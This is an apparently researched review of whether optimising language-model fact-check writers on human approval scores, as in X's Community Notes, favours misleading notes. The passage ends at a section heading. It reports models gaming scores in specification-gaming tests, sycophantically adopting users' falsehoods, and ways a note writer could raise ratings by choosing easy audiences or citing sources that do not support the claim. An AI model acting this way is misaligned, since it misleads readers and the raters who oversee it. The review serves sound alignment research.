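# Does optimising language models on approval scores make them write misleading fact checks? The evidence

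## How do ratings decide which AI-written fact checks are shown, and where does the worry come from?

Community Notes is the fact-checking system of the social network X. Volunteer contributors write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading. Other contributors rate the notes, and an open-source algorithm uses the ratings to select which notes the public sees. The system began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted or tested versions of it.

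Since September 2025, language models have also proposed notes. Developers can register an AI note writer, an automated account that submits notes through X's programming interface. By June 2026, one such system, built by X's own Community Notes team, produced 52% of the notes that reached the public, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. People still do all the rating, so an AI note writer's success is measured by human ratings, and a developer who improves those ratings may or may not make the notes more accurate.

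### From a flagged post to a displayed note

Suppose a politician posts a seven-year-old photograph of a flooded airport, says it shows this morning's storm and blames the government. Readers who doubt the post can press a button on X to request a note. X also counts indirect signs of doubt, such as replies asking its chatbot, Grok, whether the post is true. According to Miller and colleagues, X sorts the flagged posts into feeds by how many of these signals they have attracted, and AI note writers take their posts from these feeds. Human contributors can write about any post at any time.

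A person or an AI then proposes a note. X requires an AI-proposed note to be at most 280 characters long, link to a source and classify the post as misleading or not. The AI writer also fills in a yes-or-no field on whether the source is trustworthy.

Human contributors earn the right to write notes by first rating other people's. AI note writers are instead admitted based on their 50 most recent submissions. At least 95% of those notes must contain working links, and a classifier must find no harassment or abuse in at least 98% of them. A small language model called ClaimOpinion then predicts from each note's wording whether people are likely to find it helpful, and a writer with too many low predictions is not admitted. None of these three checks compares a note with the source it cites, so that is left to the raters.

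Contributors rate the note as Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and can add tags such as "Incorrect information" or "Argumentative or biased language". Purple text on the rating form marks AI-generated notes. Contributors mainly judge whether the note helps a reader understand the post, so accuracy affects the rating only to the extent that they care about it and can judge it.

The bridging algorithm, the scoring method that favours notes which people who usually disagree both rate as helpful, then gives the note one of three statuses:

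- Helpful: X displays the note under the post to everyone.
- Not Helpful: enough contributors have rated the note, and their verdict is negative.
- Needs More Ratings: the algorithm has reached no verdict, and the public does not see the note.

About one in ten proposed notes is published, and most end in Needs More Ratings. Some of these have too few ratings. Miller and colleagues put the practical minimum at about ten ratings for Helpful and five for Not Helpful, and 54% of the notes stuck in Needs More Ratings in June 2026 had fewer than ten. Others have plenty of ratings, even mostly favourable ones, but the algorithm holds a note back when its support comes mainly from one side of the political spectrum, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*.

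### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

The core of the algorithm is a formula that predicts how each rater will rate each note. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published it when the system was still a pilot:

r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here r_un is the predicted rating of note n by user u, where Not Helpful is 0, Somewhat Helpful is 0.5 and Helpful is 1. The terms on the right separate the possible reasons for that rating.

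- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of this particular rater, above or below that general tendency.
- f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's viewpoint, each a single positive or negative number. Their product is positive when rater and note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite ways.
- i_n is what remains: how much better people rate the note than leniency and shared viewpoint would lead one to expect. It serves as the note's helpfulness score.

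The algorithm starts from a large, mostly empty table of past ratings and looks for the values of all these terms that best reproduce those ratings. People who tend to like the same notes end up with similar values of f_u, although the algorithm has no data on who is on the left or the right. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) attributes a Helpful rating to a lenient rater, a helpful note, a bias that the rater and note share, or some mixture of these.

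The same ratings could often support several divisions between i_n and f_n, and here the designers put a thumb on the scale. The algorithm minimises the squared errors of its predictions plus a penalty on the size of each term:

Σ (actual rating − r_un)² + 0.15 (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 (f_u² + f_n²)

The penalty on the intercepts (μ, i_u and i_n) is five times the penalty on the viewpoint terms. Attributing approval to shared viewpoint therefore incurs a smaller penalty than attributing it to the note itself, so a note can reach a high i_n only if raters with different viewpoints like it. Wojcik and colleagues chose this deliberately because they preferred missing some good notes to displaying bad ones.

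Two invented notes on the flooded airport show the effect. Note A says that the photograph is seven years old and links to the original news report. Note B says the same and adds that the politician's party always lies about the weather. Twenty people rate each note, and 18 of them rate it Helpful. Assume that μ is 0.2, that all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and that they belong to two camps, one with f_u = +1 and the other with f_u = −1.

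Ten people from each camp rate note A, and nine of each ten like it. The average rating is 0.9 in both camps, so 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0.9 and 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0.9, which gives f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.7. Note B is rated by 18 people from the first camp, all of whom like it, and two from the second, neither of whom does. Now 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0, which gives f_n = 0.5 and i_n = 0.3. The algorithm attributes much of note B's popularity to the fact that most of its raters come from the first camp.

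The penalties then lower both scores. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that under X's current settings the penalty on i_n has the same effect as adding 8.97 ratings that give the note no credit. A note with k real ratings therefore keeps a fraction k / (k + 8.97) of the score it would otherwise have. Note A's score becomes 0.7 × 20 / 28.97, or 0.48. The same scaling applied to both penalties leaves note B with 0.18.

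| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings, first camp | 9 of 10 | 18 of 18 |
| Helpful ratings, second camp | 9 of 10 | 0 of 2 |
| Share of Helpful ratings | 90% | 90% |
| f_n after penalties | 0 | 0.55 |
| i_n after penalties | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Status | Helpful | Needs More Ratings |

Both notes would have passed a simple vote, such as the one in an early version of Birdwatch, which displayed any note with at least 84% Helpful ratings. Extra support from the first camp would also do little for note B, since another 20 Helpful ratings from that camp would raise note B's score only from 0.18 to 0.19.

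According to Laprevotte, the current core rule requires i_n of at least 0.40, f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, and other conditions, such as a minimum margin of Helpful over Not Helpful ratings. Note B meets neither numerical requirement. The limit on f_n directly restricts how divisive a note can be, since f_n "captures the polarization in its ratings" (*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, 2026). In the 2022 version, a note became Not Helpful when i_n fell to −0.08 or below. X recalculates the scores every hour, briefly holds a successful note in a preview state before displaying it, and locks its status two weeks after the note was written. In November 2025, X added a second scoring model, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the core model has evaluated them.

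A note's score depends on how many ratings it gets as well as on how much raters agree. With ten ratings instead of 20, and the same average, note A would score 0.37 and stay hidden. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 notes in Needs More Ratings that met every core condition except the 0.40 threshold, and found that a third would reach it if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. An AI note writer can therefore raise its success rate by choosing posts that many people will see, without writing better notes.

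The 2022 design also limits whose ratings count. After a first round of scoring, Wojcik and colleagues removed raters whose ratings had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, as well as raters whose own notes had done badly, and then ran the calculation again. The two filters removed about half of all raters and ratings. If most raters make the same mistake about a note, the first filter tends to remove the people who noticed it, because it keeps only raters who mostly agreed with the provisional verdicts.

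The formula uses neither the note's text nor its source. A third note on the flooded airport could be calm and well written but give the photograph the wrong date and link to a respectable-looking page that does not support it. If the same 20 people rated it as they rated note A, it would also score 0.48 and be shown. Bridging removes approval that comes from taking sides, but i_n still includes approval that both camps give for other bad reasons, such as a confident tone or an impressive link.

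### From rating notes to training models

Developers of language models already use human judgement to shape what their models write, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. The developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these preferences, so that it can score new answers without human input. They then adjust the language model over many rounds to make it more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

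Best-of-N selection uses the same kind of score with fewer resources and without changing the language model. The model writes N candidate texts, a reward model or similar scorer grades them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest grade. X's note writer already does this on a small scale. Miller and colleagues have it generate up to three drafts with each of its two language models and keep, for each model, the draft that ClaimOpinion scores best.

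Both methods optimise an approval score, which is any number that records how much raters or users liked a text, or a model's estimate of how much they would like it. The Community Notes helpfulness score is also an approval score, although its calculation filters out most partisan approval.

The idea of connecting the two comes from *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025). Three of its nine authors worked on Community Notes at X and later helped to write the description of X's AI note writer. The paper starts from the problem that volunteers can cover only a small part of what appears on the platform, because researching a claim and drafting a neutral, well-sourced note takes effort. Published notes also appear late, on average 26 hours after the post according to a figure Laprevotte cites, when most people who will ever see the post have already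 seen it.

Li and colleagues proposed that both language models and people should write notes for Community Notes, that all notes should go into one pool, and that only people should rate them. They argue that trust in the system depends much more on who evaluates the notes than on who drafts them, so it will stay legitimate however many notes language models write, as long as people do the rating.

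The worry comes from the second half of the proposal, in which the ratings would also train the models. Li and colleagues call this reinforcement learning from community feedback, or RLCF. A reward model learns to predict how various types of users would rate a note. For each new draft it simulates their ratings, and the system combines these into an expected i_n, the score that the bridging algorithm would probably assign. Developers then train the note writer to produce drafts with a high expected i_n. While ordinary RLHF often relies on the preferences of a small group of hired labellers, RLCF would draw on a large and politically varied community and reward a model for pleasing people who normally disagree.

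Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only to maximise the predicted score would settle on a safe, bland style. They suggest also rewarding novelty in style, framing and research, which would make the notes more varied but would not in itself help keep them true. They list training models to check their own sources as one of several directions for future research.

### The warning, and three claims inside it

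The first risk Li and colleagues list is that language models optimised to maximise helpfulness scores may become exceptionally skilled at producing "persuasive, emotionally resonant, and seemingly neutral notes that might not be factually accurate", which they call helpfulness hacking. They write that if rated helpfulness does not track accuracy perfectly, "highly-polished but misleading notes could be more likely to pass the approval threshold". They expect the risk to grow as models improve, because a better model could also assemble "a seemingly robust body of evidence" for almost any claim, making errors and deception harder for raters to spot.

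The wording is cautious, with a "may", "might" or "could" at every step. But its one explicit condition is very easy to meet, because no human rating tracks accuracy perfectly. Wojcik and colleagues said as much about Birdwatch in 2022, when people wrote all the notes. They pointed out that a badly written note may put readers off even if its facts are right, and that large groups may rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits what they already believe. The important questions are how far ratings diverge from accuracy and whether optimisation widens that gap.

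Li and colleagues cite three studies in support of the warning. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, examines whether models trained on human feedback show sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), by Bondarenko and colleagues, tests whether models told to beat a strong chess engine engage in specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of a goal while defeating its purpose. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, compares how well a model and paid people steer quiz-takers towards right or wrong answers. None of the three papers examines Community Notes or models trained to write fact checks.

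The distance between these studies and the warning is easier to see once the warning is taken apart, because it combines three claims.

One of the three claims is that language models are able to argue convincingly for a falsehood when someone tells or pressures them to. Researchers can test this by assigning a model the false side of a question and measuring how many people it convinces. If only this claim were true, the danger would come mainly from people who want misleading notes. They could try to register their own AI writer, because X's interface is open to the public.

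The stronger claim, about training, is that optimising a model on approval makes it write misleading text unprompted, even though its instructions ask for an accurate note. Testing this requires comparing the same model before and after the optimisation, or comparing a draft picked for its score with one picked at random. Showing that a model can deceive on request provides little evidence about whether optimisation has this effect.

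Finally, the warning assumes that raters fail to notice misleading notes. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that human evaluators judge to be correct, measures this. If training did push a model towards misleading notes but contributors caught them, contributors would rate the notes Not Helpful, and the next round of training would push the model back. If raters miss errors but training does not add to them, false notes get through at whatever rate models make ordinary mistakes, which is a real problem but a different one from helpfulness hacking.

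Helpfulness hacking in the full sense requires all three claims to be true, and the evidence for each must be judged separately. The persuasion experiment mainly provides evidence about ability, since its model was instructed to argue for wrong answers. The sycophancy study provides the most direct evidence about training, along with some evidence about what raters overlook. The chess study shows how models behave when they are told to win and have no human rater to please, so it applies to fact checks only by analogy.

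## Why would selecting on a score favour misleading text?

An imperfect match between ratings and accuracy, the only condition Li and colleagues attach to their warning, is not enough to favour misleading notes. If raters reward accuracy even slightly, picking the highest-rated of several drafts will usually pick a more accurate one. Selection does harm only under further conditions, which a small model illustrates.

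### A score made of accuracy and polish

Suppose a language model drafts several notes on the same post. Each draft has some degree of accuracy and some amount of polish, meaning features that raise its ratings without making it more accurate, such as a confident tone. Put both on a scale where the average draft has 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Assume that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that they are independent, so polished drafts are neither more nor less accurate than plain ones. Raters then give each draft this score:

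score = ρ · accuracy + √(1 − ρ²) · polish

Here ρ is the correlation between score and accuracy. Raters reward only accuracy when ρ = 1 and only polish when ρ = 0. The square root keeps the spread of scores the same for every ρ.

If ρ = 0.5, a draft that scores one standard deviation above average is, on average, 0.5 standard deviations above average in accuracy and 0.87 in polish. The best of three random drafts has an expected score 0.85 standard deviations above average, so its expected accuracy is about 0.4 standard deviations above average and its expected polish about 0.7.

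| Drafts to choose from | Mean score of the winner | Mean accuracy | Mean polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.53 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.81 |

Selection improves accuracy at every step as long as ρ is positive, though a lower ρ makes the gain smaller. Polish grows faster than accuracy, so anyone who reads the winner's score as a measure of its accuracy will think it twice as accurate as it is.

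This result assumes that accuracy and polish are independent. They may instead be negatively correlated, because the cleanest and most confident draft may be the one that leaves out an awkward fact. With the same weights as before, if that correlation falls below −0.58, higher-scoring drafts tend to be less accurate, so selection lowers accuracy.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version of this that needs no bell curves. Best-of-N selection changes the rate of any trait, such as agreeing with a falsehood, by

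N · Cov(trait, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the model's own drafts that a given draft equals or beats on score. Selection makes a bad trait more common if the covariance is positive, which means that the trait is over-represented among high-scoring drafts. As N grows, U^(N−1) shrinks towards zero for all but the very best-scoring drafts, so only those matter. A score can therefore favour accurate drafts on average and still pick false ones at large N, if a few false drafts sit at the very top.

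Shapira and colleagues also tested this on factual questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. On 30–40% of the questions, public reward models scored answers that agreed with the user higher on average than answers that corrected the user. Best-of-N selection made agreement more frequent on those questions and less frequent on the others. An overall correlation between score and accuracy can hide this difference between questions. For example, Community Notes contributors might rate accurate notes higher on most posts but inaccurate notes higher where both political camps share a misconception. Selecting on their ratings would then improve most notes but make those on shared misconceptions worse.

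### How the share of inaccurate notes can grow

Readers see only the notes that pass the threshold for Helpful, so they are affected only by the inaccurate notes that pass. Suppose 900 of 1,000 proposed notes are accurate. If accurate notes pass 20% of the time and inaccurate ones 5%, X shows 180 accurate notes and five inaccurate ones. The table adds two changes that optimisation might bring.

| Hypothetical case | Inaccurate share of proposed notes | Pass rate, accurate | Pass rate, inaccurate | Displayed notes | Inaccurate share of displayed notes |
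|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 10% | 20% | 5% | 185 | 2.7% |
| Pass rates rise | 10% | 25% | 15% | 240 | 6.3% |
| The writer also makes more errors | 20% | 25% | 15% | 230 | 13% |

All these percentages are invented, though a study that Miller and colleagues cite did find that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate.

In every row, the displayed notes are more accurate than the proposed ones, so rating still works as a filter. But the number of inaccurate notes displayed rises from 5 in the first row to 30 in the last. A developer who counted only displayed notes would see the total rise by about a quarter, which would look like an improvement.

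The damage in the second row comes from the unequal rise in pass rates. If optimisation instead raised every note's score by the same amount, enough to lift the pass rate of accurate notes from 20% to 25%, the pass rate of inaccurate notes would rise only from 5% to about 7%, and their share of displayed notes from 2.7% to 3.0%. This assumes that the scores of accurate and inaccurate notes are normally distributed with the same spread. For the pass rate of inaccurate notes to reach 15%, optimisation has to add features that help inaccurate notes much more than accurate ones. Smoother prose probably doesn't do this, but a link that looks authoritative without supporting the claim might, because an accurate note usually has a real source already and gains little from a false one.

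### Goodhart's law and the size of rare errors

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern summarised as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is based on the economist Charles Goodhart's earlier observation, in 1975, that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the severity of the effect depends on the measure's rare, large errors. The paper treats the measure as the true goal plus an error. If the goal and the errors are both normally distributed, as in the accuracy and polish model, the measure loses its value among the top candidates only very slowly. If the errors instead have a heavy tail, huge errors are uncommon but far more common than under a normal distribution.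 An extremely high score is then more likely to reflect a huge error than an excellent candidate.

If the measure's errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among top scorers, and stricter selection does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that even a measure with a correlation of 0.9 is then safe only for selecting about the top half of candidates or more. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

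Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption in earlier work that the errors are independent of the goal. With normal distributions, optimising the measure still raises the goal as long as the goal varies more than the error does. In a heavy-tailed example where the largest errors went with the lowest values of the goal, optimisation pushed the goal towards its minimum.

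For fact checks, a heavy-tailed error would be something like an invented quotation that seems to settle the matter and raises a draft's score far above the rest. A contributor can rate a note no higher than Helpful, which limits the error in any single rating, but a reward model's score often has no upper limit.

### Choosing among drafts and training the writer

Best-of-N selection can only pick drafts that the model would have written anyway. If one draft in 1,000 contains a fabricated source, best-of-3 selection can raise that rate to at most three in 1,000, even if the score always favours fabrication. The limit is higher for common errors. If 10% of drafts are inaccurate and the score always prefers them, 27% of the selected drafts will be inaccurate. The limit also rises with N, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that a larger N makes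 it easier to find outputs that exploit a reward model's errors.

Training has no comparable limit, because each round starts from a model that the previous round has changed. A habit that appeared in one draft in 1,000 can become routine. Training can also change what the model does before it writes, such as which sources it looks for and whether it decides that a post needs a note. X's own writer uses both methods. It selects among drafts, and it uses one model that, according to Miller and colleagues, has had extra training on Community Notes data.

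### What happens when optimisation goes too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimise a language model against a reward model before the results get worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They had it judge 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its judgements. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked its scores from both reward models.

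The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose, peaked and then fell, under both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. For best-of-N, the large model's score followed this curve:

true score = d · (α − β · d)

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised outputs have moved from the original model's. α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. Beyond that point, the true result is worse than it was before optimisation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reserve the term "reward hacking" for this last stretch.

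The accuracy and polish model cannot produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues likewise note that if the reward model's errors were only normally distributed noise, the true score would always rise with the predicted one. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces text unlike anything the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping. A reward model trained on Community Notes could learn to associate links to official websites with good notes. A writer optimised against it might then add official links that have little to do with the claim.

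Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline. The size of the language model made little difference, as versions with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same distance. This is weak evidence against Li and colleagues' expectation that the risk will grow as models improve, because Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes and thought neither could deliberately manipulate a reward model, as later models might.

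Later work has extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues, 2024) found overoptimisation in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a stand-in rater of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 drafts per question, to find out how much further a developer with more preference data can optimise before the answers get worse.

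The best achievable gain grew slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Taken literally, that means 500 times as many comparisons increase the gain by only about 40%. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the preference labels. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it with human preferences or by actually training the writer.

All these experiments measure the gap between a rater and a model of that rater. In Community Notes, contributors would partly correct for that gap by rejecting notes that only the reward model scores highly. Helpfulness hacking involves a second gap, between what raters approve and what is true. Gao and colleagues call the equivalent gap the main limitation of their study, because human labellers may choose answers that only appear to match what they want. If contributors themselves approve of an error,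 their ratings will not correct it, and a more accurate reward model will only predict their approval better.

### From chess to human raters

Bondarenko and colleagues showed that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may try to win at chess by exploiting the rules of the set-up in ways nobody intended. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes that study as a single toy setting and presents a broader test.

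One study tested leading models from several companies in eight situations, five of which involved no coding. In each, a model could score well by doing something its users would not want, such as making up an answer when the task description was missing. Every model did so at least sometimes in most situations. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least often.

To test whether training caused the exploitation, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Exploitation was more frequent after training in all four pairs, with relative increases ranging from 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit anything.

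This supports the idea that training on a score can make a model pursue scores in situations it never trained on, but it is much weaker evidence about persuading human raters. All the trained models had learned partly from mathematics and coding problems, where a program checks the answer. A faulty program accepts the same trick every time, but a person may notice it, and other contributors can rate the same note. The increase was also much smaller on tasks other than coding, and fact checking is one of those tasks.

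The setting closest to Community Notes involved a customer service agent that was supposed to give every customer a link for rating it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured how much more often it withheld the link from hostile customers than from friendly ones. Withholding links this way raises the agent's average rating by influencing who rates it, without making any false statement more convincing. An AI note writer could do something similar by choosing posts whose readers are easy to please.

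Explicitly telling models not to use a particular exploit made nearly all of them use it less often. These instructions brought exploitation close to zero in a sales task but had less effect on coding. They work best when the developer already knows the exploit. A developer can tell a note writer never to cite a source that does not support its claim, but cannot list in advance every way a note might mislead.

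## Do raters and reward models prefer a convincing falsehood to a correction?

Of the three studies that Li and colleagues cite, the one on sycophancy is the most relevant to the gap between what raters approve and what is true. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that five AI assistants were sycophantic, then looked for a cause in human ratings. The assistants date from 2023, so their rates of sycophancy are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the tests.

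### Models that give way to the user

In the best-known test, researchers asked an assistant a factual question, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to its answer, and then asked for a final answer. The reply contained no new information, yet Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions and changed its answer on 86%. GPT-4 was the least affected, but it still admitted mistakes on 42% and changed its answer on 32%. More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and Claude 1.3's accuracy fell by 27% on average. The results were similar when the assistant had stated at least 95% confidence in its answer.

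The assistants' accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure". LLaMA 2 was affected most. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user credited a poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

An AI note writer has no user who pushes back, but it works on posts that readers have flagged as doubtful. A model that easily accepts suggestions might find fault with an accurate post just because it was flagged. These tests do not measure whether that happens, and they cannot show where sycophancy comes from, because all five assistants had gone through several kinds of training.

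### What the ratings reward

To see whether human ratings encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowd-workers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more authoritative, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. A Bayesian logistic regression then estimated how much each feature contributed to the workers' choices:

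P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the feature's weight, and σ converts the total into a probability, so a total of zero becomes 50%. The Bayesian analysis starts by assuming that every weight is probably close to zero, then updates that assumption using the data.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices held out from its training data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. No single feature changed the probability that a response was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Truthfulness also raised that probability.

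Small effects can add up to favour a false reply, even when raters reward truth. If truthfulness, an authoritative tone and good writing were each worth the full 6 points, a false reply that beat a true one on both tone and writing would win 56% of the time. Raters may also reward truth less than the regression suggests, because GPT-4 decided which reply was more truthful and would have counted as true any falsehood that convinced it.

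### A persuasive falsehood against a correction

In the most direct test, Sharma and colleagues used 266 misconceptions. About half came from a podcast on health myths and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. The team sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Claude 2 rated each one to be true. They ranged from "climate change is a hoax" in the easiest level to the belief that the sun looks yellow from space in the hardest.

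In each case a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers compared three kinds of reply:

- a bare correction of one line, such as "That seems wrong to me."
- an explained correction, which refuted the misconception in a paragraph
- a sycophantic reply, which argued persuasively that the misconception was true.

The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the correction with an explanation highest, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply above that correction 45% of the time.

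The test compared an exceptionally persuasive falsehood with an ordinary correction, so neither figure measures how often raters approve of ordinary errors. The sycophantic replies came from a model instructed to "deceive and fool humans into believing incorrect statements", and the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. They describe no such selection for the corrections. This design suits the test's purpose of simulating a highly capable but sycophantic model. The 95% also probably reflects a preference for a full paragraph over a single line as much as any preference for falsehood.

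The 45% also comes from only about 33 misconceptions, so sampling error alone allows for anything from roughly 28% to 62%. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the statements may be true, and any that are would probably have ended up at the hardest level, because Claude 2 would have rated them plausible. One of the hardest "misconceptions" is that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, which is at least defensible.

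Five crowd-workers per misconception then compared the explained correction with the sycophantic reply. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the difficulty rose.

Like Community Notes raters, these workers were judging a reply to somebody else's mistaken claim, so the sycophantic reply did not flatter them personally. If they chose it, they probably found it convincing or already shared the misconception, and either can happen to a contributor reading a note under a stranger's post.

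The researchers told the crowd-workers not to consult outside sources, whereas contributors who rate notes can open a note's link or search the web. The tags contributors attach to real notes give some indication of whether they do. Contributors also choose which notes to rate, so they may know more about the subject than a random crowd-worker, or care more about its politics.

### What selection and training changed

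Sharma and colleagues also measured the effect of optimising against a reward model by applying best-of-N selection, with N up to 32, to a version of Claude 1.3 that had not been instructed to deceive. Selection with Claude 2's reward model made the chosen replies less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a wrong attribution. It could have reduced sycophancy further, since the same reward model consistently selected less sycophantic replies when the researchers began the conversation with an explicit request for truthful answers.

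Selecting among candidates also reduced sycophancy when the model generating them was instructed to deceive. But at the hardest level, even with 4,096 candidates, about 75% of the selected replies failed to refute the misconception. A selector that always chose a truthful reply when there was one would have reduced this to about 25%. So for around half of these misconceptions, the reward model ranked a misleading reply above an available truthful one.

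Reinforcement learning gave less reassuring results. As this training progressed, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. A second model also gave more biased feedback and adopted users' wrong answers more often, but its repetition of their mistakes showed no clear trend. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier training had probably contributed.

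This is limited evidence that optimising on approval makes models less truthful, since some forms of sycophancy rose and others fell. Agreeing with a user also differs from misleading an independent evaluator, and only misleading an evaluator closely resembles helpfulness hacking.

### When optimisation amplifies sycophancy

Mixed results are what one would expect from the theory of Shapira and colleagues. Their rule for best-of-N selection has a counterpart for RLHF. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β · reward) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The reward is the reward model's score, and β measures how hard the developers optimise. The rate at which the model agrees with a false claim then changes by

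Cov(agreement, e^(β · reward)) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(β · reward), and both Z and the covariance refer to the replies of the model before training. Under light optimisation the condition becomes simpler: sycophancy rises if replies that agree with the false claim have a higher average reward than replies that correct it.

Suppose that a model agrees with a false claim in 20% of its replies, that agreement earns a reward of 1 and correction 0, and that β is 1. Training raises the rate of agreement to 40%. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time before training, the rate would rise to less than 3%. Optimisation at this strength therefore adds few false agreements to the replies of a model that nearly always gets the facts right.

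Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in reward to a bias among the people who label the training data. They consider pairs of replies in which one agrees with a false claim and the other corrects it, and define the bias as the average log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing reply. If this average is positive, a reward model that fits the labellers' choices perfectly will favour agreement.

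A reward model can favour corrections even if labellers prefer the reply that agrees with a falsehood in most pairs, because log-odds give great weight to lopsided judgements. Suppose labellers favour the agreeing reply by 55% to 45% in nine pairs out of ten, and reject it by 95% to 5% in the tenth. The average log-odds are then −0.11, so the reward model will favour corrections.

Labellers may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they hold the same false belief as the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the question and rates the answer. If they are right, Community Notes has an advantage, because most of a note's raters did not write the post. This does not help when the raters share the misconception.

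Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false claim:

corrected reward = reward − λ · agreement, with λ = max{0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀)}

Here m₁ is the average of e^(β · reward) among agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average among correcting ones. In the example above, λ is 1 and the rate of agreement stays at 20%. The penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy but does not remove what was already there. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to prevent the increase, the penalty changes the result of RLHF the least. They have not trained a model with it, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

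A developer of note writers would face a more basic obstacle, because the penalty applies only to false claims. The developer would already have to know which claims are false, which is what the note writer is meant to find out.

### How much of the pressure comes from ratings

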